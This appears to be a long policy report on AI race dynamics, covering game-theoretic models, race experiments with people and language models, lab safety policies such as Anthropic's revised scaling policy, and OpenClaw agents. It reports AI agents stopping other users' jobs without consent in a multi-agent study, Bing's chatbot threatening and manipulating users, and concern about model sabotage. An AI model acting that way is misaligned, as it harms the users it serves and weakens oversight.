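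In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda gives the same reason for racing. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies in this position may want industry-wide regulation out of self-interest, because it would relieve the pressure on all of them. This could explain why some AI leaders invest billions in development while asking for stronger rules.

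In this model, how limits on computing power or other resources affect the risk of catastrophe depends on the size of the market. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, however, firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make a catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives, so limiting resources could increase the risk. Above that size, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely.

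Tan (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models when to deploy AGI. Because a catastrophe would harm both competitors equally, the harm cancels out when each compares deploying with waiting. In the paper's invented example, raising the harm from 100 to 1,000 makes winning worth −370 and losing worth −400, but the difference between them remains 30. Tan calls the conditions under which firms deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Tan also thinks disasters short of extinction would not stop the race, because the first to deploy would still take nearly everything.

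The loss from a catastrophe cancels out of a firm's decision only if the firm's own restraint leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Suppose that waiting lowered that chance from 40% to 35%. If the loss is 100, waiting reduces the expected loss by 5, which is less than the 30 a firm gains by winning. If the loss is 1,000, waiting reduces it by 50 and becomes the better choice. A non-fatal disaster might also lead governments to impose liability or a common rule. Tan's two remedies, making a developer liable for the harm to both sides and sharing the prize with the loser, depend on changes of that kind. The claim about non-fatal disasters therefore applies only while the rules stay the same.

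*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the idea that rivals must race. In the earlier example about human approval, each firm did better by dropping the check whatever its rival did, which is the defining feature of a prisoner's dilemma. In the AGI example, a firm whose rival is certain to wait gets 0 by waiting and −10 by going ahead, so it waits. If it expects the rival to go ahead, racing gives it an even chance of −10 or −40, an average of −25, while waiting gives −40, so it races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable but both sides prefer restraint.

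The game the rivals are playing depends on how likely and how bad they think a catastrophe is. If winning is worth W and a catastrophe is a loss of D, the race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is one in three if W is 50 and D is 100, and one in ten if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Above the threshold, an agreement would need no penalties once each side was sure the other would keep to it, though that assurance could be very hard to get. Decision-makers may also put the threshold higher than an outsider would. One commenter pointed out that a leader who expects advanced AI to cure ageing might value winning enormously.

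In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that this applies to a choice made before the race begins, while real competitors already assume that their rivals are accelerating. The disagreement is partly about whether rivals who are already racing can still convince each other that they will stop.

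### Restraint without an outside enforcer

Rivals may find it easier to trust each other if they can observe and respond to each other's actions. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government to make them. At any moment, each firm can set how fast its capability grows, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety, which could mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, a disaster could strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

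In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises, with α larger than β. The firms are "pacing" when both advance at speed g, the same speed as safety. Whether they pace depends on the danger they would face by racing, expressed as a single "effective hazard".

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β)**, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Racing adds 1 − g to their speed, and the extra profit outweighs the danger even when both do it.
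- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α**, racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.
- **Above (1 − g)α**, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not, because a firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival races on.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advances faster, at g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A much smaller danger is then enough to sustain restraint, because a firm gives up less speed by keeping pace with safety research.

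In the middle range, the firms can enforce restraint themselves. Each paces as long as the other does, and if either stops pacing, both race forever. The threat is credible because a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead would not slow down alone, because if its rival kept racing, it would earn about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

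The arrangement can fail in two ways. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader prefers to race forever, because by waiting it would lose years of growth while the danger continued. Firms may also hide new models until they deploy them, so one could race in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival responded. In the middle range, if the possible danger also stays below the upper boundary, pacing survives only if firms reveal models soon enough after developing them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would help.

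Information has opposite effects in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, teams choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only leads them to cut those precautions further. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly and can make their restraint depend on what they see. The repeated model seems more realistic for frontier labs, although it assumes that two firms agree about the danger and that safety advances at the same speed regardless of how much they spend on it.

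### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up development. In the paper's model, three frontier labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Racing labs devote 50%, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would devote 0.06%, the period would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

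These figures describe a scenario and do not estimate what real labs will do. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had chosen them by judgment, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would choose the 50% share. The model produces only the results for the common rule, which depend on further assumptions, such as computing power that doubles every six months. They also require safety research to continue during the delay. If it stopped, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. With a racing period of 36 months, the model gives 84 months under the common rule.

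Racing labs go beyond the common rule for two reasons. First, a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the market. In the model, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all are level. Second, a catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three, but when choosing a speed, each lab counts only a third of the hazard that the industry as a whole would count.

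Gan measures both forces by how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a lab accepts it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, which compensates for receiving the money a month later. If the lab counts only a third of the hazard, the required reduction triples to 0.75%. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%. The next table shows the results with only one force present. Its figure of 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

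| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which factor is changed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. Making labs count the whole hazard first lowers it to 33%, leaving the contest to explain only the remaining 39% of the difference. The order matters because the two factors multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard acts as if every reward for speed were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the difference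 and labs' failure to count the whole hazard explains 35%.

This ranking depends on the scenario. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, or the racing period is shorter than about 13 months, labs don't choose the 50% share that Gan assumed, however strong the competition.

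In Gan's model, voluntary restraint by one lab lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of the one achieved when the same limit binds all three labs. The UChicago Harris article is more hopeful about a single firm's commitment and says that competitors should slow down in response. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the business a losing lab keeps, and by speeding up if it is small.

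Requiring more safety work has a limited effect because racing labs also put more of their computing power into research. If every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise their research share to 75%, the most the requirement allows, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that sets no limit on speed.

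Complete openness would work as well as a common rule in this model. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would face the full effect of the hazard it added. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish reaches foreign competitors too.

### What people did in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also had a higher payoff in every round, earning 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

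The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so the average was nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 40% chance of losing everything.

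Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The rate of unsafe play was almost identical at 60% and 90%. The researchers later added the 10% condition because their theory predicted a clearer difference at low risk.

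In 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the clearest other pattern was a reaction to the rival. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in that round. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048) and lost it without players' first moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates link a bigger lead to slightly more unsafe play. The rules also encouraged players who were behind to gamble, since only winners and tied players could suffer a setback.

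Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these exploratory results are associations. A bigger limitation is that every player had a rival. Without a comparison group that developed the same technology alone, the experiment cannot show how much competition increased unsafe play. The payoffs alone gave players a reason to choose Unsafe in every round.

### AI systems as players and as representatives

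In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the game with seven language models and extended it to groups of up to five. In initial comprehension tests, the models often recalled the rules well but were poor at keeping track of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving a model correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for its answers, could change its later moves even though the game was the same.

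The AI models did not share a common strategy. Some with similar overall rates of unsafe play reacted quite differently to a rival's moves or to their own position. In groups of three to five, adding competitors had no consistent effect, although most formal models predict that it increases danger. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and warn against using a model's choice of Safe or Unsafe in the game to measure its general safety. A company could not assume that an AI system making its competitive decisions would behave like a person or like another AI system.

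*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) addresses the question of access more directly, because it studies agents that already have access. Each agent acts for a different person and can change something that everyone shares, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The study compared teams of these agents with a single agent that served all the users, across 77 scenarios in four settings. The single agent did better in every setting. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with agents that could send each other messages.

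| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes made in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and bookings. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

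Some of the failures looked like rivalry. With the shared computing budget, agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value overall, though it could still hurt the users whose jobs were stopped.

Other failures came from inaction. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. At the clinic, when facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, Claude Opus 5 teams often failed to use information they had. In 80% of the cases they missed, at least one agent had learned every relevant fact by the end. Opus 5 teams did better at the clinic when their agents could not message each other, so more communication did not always help.

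Clear shared instructions helped more. Paliskara and colleagues told all the clinic agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. In the software queue, a lead agent and a shared order of priorities raised the result to 97%. These instructions work somewhat like a common rule, though the agents gave up no competitive advantage by following them.

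The experiment shows that separate grants of access, each reasonable for its own user, can together have an effect nobody wanted. The researchers gave every agent this access, so the experiment does not show that competition led people to grant it. The single agent also saw all the requests together, so its advantage came partly from better information.

### What carries over to decisions about access

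Models that depend on a single, enormous prize apply poorly to organisations such as hospitals and brokers. One that gives an AI agent more access may win some business, but its competitors can usually copy it. Gan's figures of 18 and 69 months therefore cannot be used to estimate how much faster rivalry makes such organisations hand over decisions. Gan also leaves out revenue from customers, a main reason companies deploy agents. Two conclusions still apply because they do not depend on such a prize: competitors take too much risk when others bear part of the harm, and one competitor's restraint usually achieves less than a common rule.

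Whether the catastrophe is shared matters just as much. When an agent deletes a company's database, most of the loss falls on that company, so the loss does not cancel out as it does in Tan's model. Worse accidents should then make the company more careful, but its rivals have little reason to hold back for its sake. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms restrain each other because a disaster at either would ruin both. Autonomous weapons may be closer to the original models. Tan, whose model is already about deployment, suggests them as another case in which the winner gains a great deal and everyone shares the catastrophe.

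Restraint that depends on watching rivals would also be difficult. Competitors often can't tell whether a person still approves a product's actions, even when they can see that the product has become faster. A firm could drop human approval long before anyone noticed, much as a lab could hide a new model.

The race game resembles deployment in that players risked only their own earnings. If its main pattern holds for real companies, they should be most likely to drop a check soon after a rival does. The game is less realistic in sparing losing players from setbacks, since an AI agent can cause an expensive accident even at a company that is far behind.

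None of the race models includes dependence or estimates what it would cost a company to withdraw an agent's access. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can stop developing at any time but cannot give up capability it already has.

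## Release dates and safety promises at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

In models of an AI race, a developer can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. An AI company's main precautions are the tests it runs before releasing a model and its promises about what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Hospitals, brokers and others who later give the model access to their systems rely on both, because they can seldom repeat the developer's tests. Between 2023 and 2026, several companies shortened their tests or rewrote their promises, and some named competitors as a reason.

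### Bing and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it gained users so quickly that Google's management declared a "code red". On February 6, 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, and opened it to a small group of testers. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, presented a new version of its Bing search engine built on an OpenAI model. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance".

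An advertisement for Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on February 8, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Microsoft's presentation also contained errors, including wrong figures from a company's financial results, but its shares had no comparable fall. So investors were probably worried about Google's position in search as well as Bard's accuracy. That worry gave Google reason to check Bard more carefully but also to release it sooner.

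Microsoft had given its chatbot live access to web search and was admitting people from a waiting list. In long conversations the chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On February 17 Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. It began relaxing the limits within a week, and by June it allowed 30 exchanges per conversation and 300 per day. Microsoft could restrict the chatbot quickly and with little disruption because few people depended on it yet.

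An email from Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, is direct evidence of rivalry at the company. The New York Times reported that he told colleagues it would be a fatal error to worry at that moment about things they could fix later. He expected the first company to introduce such a product to win in the long term. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against adding the model to Bing too quickly. Microsoft said it released early because it could not find every fault in the laboratory and needed to see how people used the product. That may be true, but it does not explain why the release had to come that week.

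### Less time for testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch before Google's event. The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. If the newspapers' sources are right, competition with Google limited the time for safety testing. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

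The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but that some had less than a week for o3, a much more capable model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had access to o3 for three weeks before release and said that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time.

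The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Companies had also begun to release models more often, with smaller improvements, and even a company without rivals might spend less time testing a small improvement. The number of days spent testing is therefore a poor measure of thoroughness, though automation does not help with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

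In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to do more safety tests, even though Chinese companies were releasing strong open models. It released the model in August. A mistake would have been permanent because a company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas it can restrict or withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, as Microsoft did with Bing.

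### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. A new clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

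Under the clause, a company judges a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what already exists, instead of its absolute risk, meaning whether it is safe enough. This can create a collective-action problem among careful companies. Suppose one careless developer has created a 10% chance of disaster, and each of four others would add one percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each of the four could truthfully say that it added little risk, but together they would raise the chance to 14%.

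OpenAI's conditions would limit this effect if the company applied them strictly, but it would be judging its own compliance. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but not that it weakened any of them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had made the strongest promise of this kind. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. More dangerous capabilities required stronger protection against misuse and theft. The company promised to pause training, delay release, or both if it became able to build more powerful models faster than it could protect them.

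Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. The company designed the tests to give a warning when a model was still slightly below the level of capability that worried the company. If a test gave this warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff analysed the risk. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.

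Two provisions dealt with competition. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and said in a footnote that it would not use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, except in an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state whose reckless development was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the announcement, Anthropic (2023) hoped that other frontier labs would adopt the same standard and start a "race to the top", in which companies competed by solving safety problems. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, Anthropic said that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

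The exception soon widened. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy's second version, from October 2024, included a clause about less careful rivals, six months before OpenAI's policy did. The clause remained in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the risk Anthropic added would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The clause, which was also in a footnote, reversed the 2023 footnote. The main text still required Anthropic to replace an unprotected model with a weaker one, or to pause training, if no interim measure was good enough.

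### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced this system on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates the steps the company will take regardless of its rivals' actions from those it recommends for the whole industry.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Use equivalent interim measures, or else withdraw the model or pause training | No general duty to pause |
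| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Anthropic will keep or strengthen them regardless of rivals |
| Security against theft by states | Required if AI greatly accelerates AI development | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI able to do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must argue that it has reduced the risk of misaligned goals to an acceptable level | No separate requirement at this level |
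| Public account of risk | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when a model is released | A Risk Report every three to six months |

In the new Risk Reports, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which the policy says are not hard commitments. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' systems would be dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must approve the report. In that case, the report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to encourage regulation.

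An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
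- **All competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- **One competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments requires a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. In that situation, a pause would hurt Anthropic most, and Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the deepest cuts to precautions. If every company made the second commitment, promising to be careful only once all the others were, they could all keep their promises without changing anything. The appendix also acknowledges that Anthropic will often lack the information to tell which situation it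 is in. Fudenberg and Koh's firms had the same difficulty, since their mutual restraint depended on seeing each other's unreleased models.

### Later revisions

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 stated that the company remained free to pause in cases the appendix did not cover. Anthropic (2026) described this in its change log as a clarification, since version 3.0 had not forbidden a pause. In the appendix of version 3.4, Anthropic (2026) says that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. That leaves the decision with the company's leaders, whereas the 2023 policy was meant to settle it in advance.

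Version 3.2 let the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 reduced the staff guaranteed to see unredacted reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

Version 3.4 also revised the threshold for automated AI research, which the appendix uses to define "highly capable" models. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. A steady pace of progress would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic chose this definition because it thinks the threshold should mark the start of rapid self-improvement. As a result, AI could be doing a large part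 of Anthropic's research before the appendix required the company to consider a delay.

### Anthropic's reasons

Version 3.0 cites a collective-action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research and influence the field, and the world might become less safe. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor noted that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

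Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change that were not about rivals. Its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Uncertain results gave Anthropic a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act.

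Some of the planned safeguards may also have been unachievable. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was not possible at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company with no competitors would have faced the same obstacle, but it could have waited for years and lost only time and revenue. Anthropic expected that waiting would also mean losing its place at the frontier.

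Williams and Freund also describe how the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because announcing that it had could force the company into very expensive measures or a pause. They think it is better to admit this than to keep a commitment the company would not honour. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the policy changed, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that this was already becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

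### The critics' case

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. Some had joined or supported the company partly because they believed it would stop if it could not make its models safe. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly rebuked someone for saying that the conditions for a pause were unclear. He later said he had claimed only that the policy stated its limits clearly, not that they would never change.

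Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the clause about rivals had been public since 2024. Mowshowitz replies that the clause covered cases where someone else had crossed a dangerous threshold first. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could be the first to cross one, unless it was far enough ahead for the appendix to apply. He also expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and to encourage those who never wanted to slow down.

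Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept its word. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says the company should never have published it. He thinks Anthropic should stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but he would not want it to stop merely because of this policy. He argues that breaking a promise should have consequences even when keeping it would be a mistake, because otherwise nobody can rely on the next one. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for announcing the change before it needed to use it, and for standing by its limits in its dispute with the Pentagon.

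Williams and Freund were less worried about losing the pause itself, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they still saw a loss, because releasing a model in breach of the old promise would have caused a public outcry, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act. They thought a report that calls the risk too high and then justifies the release would not have the same effect. They also argued that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had. Its chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026.

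### Would a pause by one company help?

The defence of the change depends on what the other companies would do. Anthropic claims that restraint by one company could make matters worse, which is a stronger claim than the common one that it achieves little. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab still makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely. But the model does not distinguish careful labs from careless ones, so it leaves out Anthropic's main concern, that a company that does less safety research could take the lead.

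The defence is therefore right only if Anthropic makes the frontier safer by staying there, through its research, its example or its influence on governments. That benefit must also be larger than the danger from another powerful model and the added pressure on rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, which is some evidence of influence. But Anthropic's example could also spread a weaker policy. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will drop their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

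A leading company would probably keep its position if it delayed a release by a few weeks to finish a safeguard, but would almost certainly lose it if the delay lasted several years. The argument against a long pause by one company is therefore not a good argument against a short one. Version 3.0 removed the general duty to pause, whether for weeks or for years.

Of the episodes between 2023 and 2026, this one includes the clearest statement that competition was a reason for giving up a limit. The limit applied to a future situation that Anthropic feared but wrote had "not yet arisen", and the company did not remove any safeguard already in use. Its board could restore the old wording after consulting the Trust, but people who felt misled by the first promise would have less reason to believe a second.

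### Pressure from investors

Companies may also hurry because they have to earn back what they have spent. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Its annualized revenue was then about $20 billion. At $175 billion a year, OpenAI would have about $44 billion in computing costs if it held back a new model for three months, and the model would earn nothing in that time. Altman had said the month before that OpenAI would most likely go public because it needed so much capital.

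The large technology companies also have a financial reason to release products early, even when no competitor is about to do so. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, much of it on data centres, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, published by The Next Web that month. Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. Competition adds to the pressure, because customers may buy from a rival if a product is delayed.

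Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. Ordinary shareholders would have almost no power to overrule a decision to pause, Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters. Investors could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for its next models.

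Neither version 3.0 nor Anthropic's explanation of it mentions investors as a reason for the change. A company might not admit to such a reason, but the claim that investors caused the change is still an inference from their interests. Version 3.0 contains nothing like Anthropic's 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, so a future pause could be harder to pay for even if the company's leaders wanted one.

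### What survived, and what the law now requires

Some costly safeguards have lasted through several years of strong competition. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of protection, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says its safety policy pushed it to develop these filters and that their cost was reasonable. Some other companies have added similar filters. Williams and Freund count twelve companies, including Anthropic, that have published safety frameworks. This is evidence against the claim that competitors always cut safety checks, though mainly for checks that a company can carry out without stopping its work.

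Laws now require some of what AI companies first promised voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply.

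Williams and Freund find that the content of Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly matches what is expected in California and under the European code. Competition is therefore unlikely to end this kind of disclosure, since the same rules apply to Anthropic's rivals.

These rules do much less to restore the promise to pause. California lets each company decide what its framework says, so a developer can weaken its commitments as long as it explains why. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the cost of delaying an important model. The European code goes further, since its signatories agree not to proceed with a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. But each company proposes its own standard for acceptable risk, and a competitor that has not signed can try to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

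## OpenClaw: AI agents with full access to a computer

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that turns a language model into an AI agent on a person's own computer. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025. Frontier labs decide how thoroughly to test their models, but the computer's owner alone decides what OpenClaw can access. In March 2026, several Chinese local governments offered companies money to build on it, while national regulators warned about its security.

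### How it works

OpenClaw supplies tools, a memory and a schedule to a separate AI model that the user picks, such as Claude or ChatGPT. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called the gateway, which runs in the background and connects the model to chat apps, where the owner types instructions. If the model responds with a command, the gateway runs it on the computer and returns the result to the model, which then selects its next step.

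The agent's memory consists of ordinary text files. One holds long-term notes, others record each day's events, and several contain the agent's instructions and a description of its owner. OpenClaw adds the instruction files to the model's input at every turn. The agent can edit all of them, so its behaviour can change without the owner changing any settings.

The scheduler lets the agent act when nobody has written to it. By default, the gateway prompts the model every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, which might include answering new email. Owners can also schedule tasks for particular times and download "skills", add-ons that let the agent do things like control household appliances.

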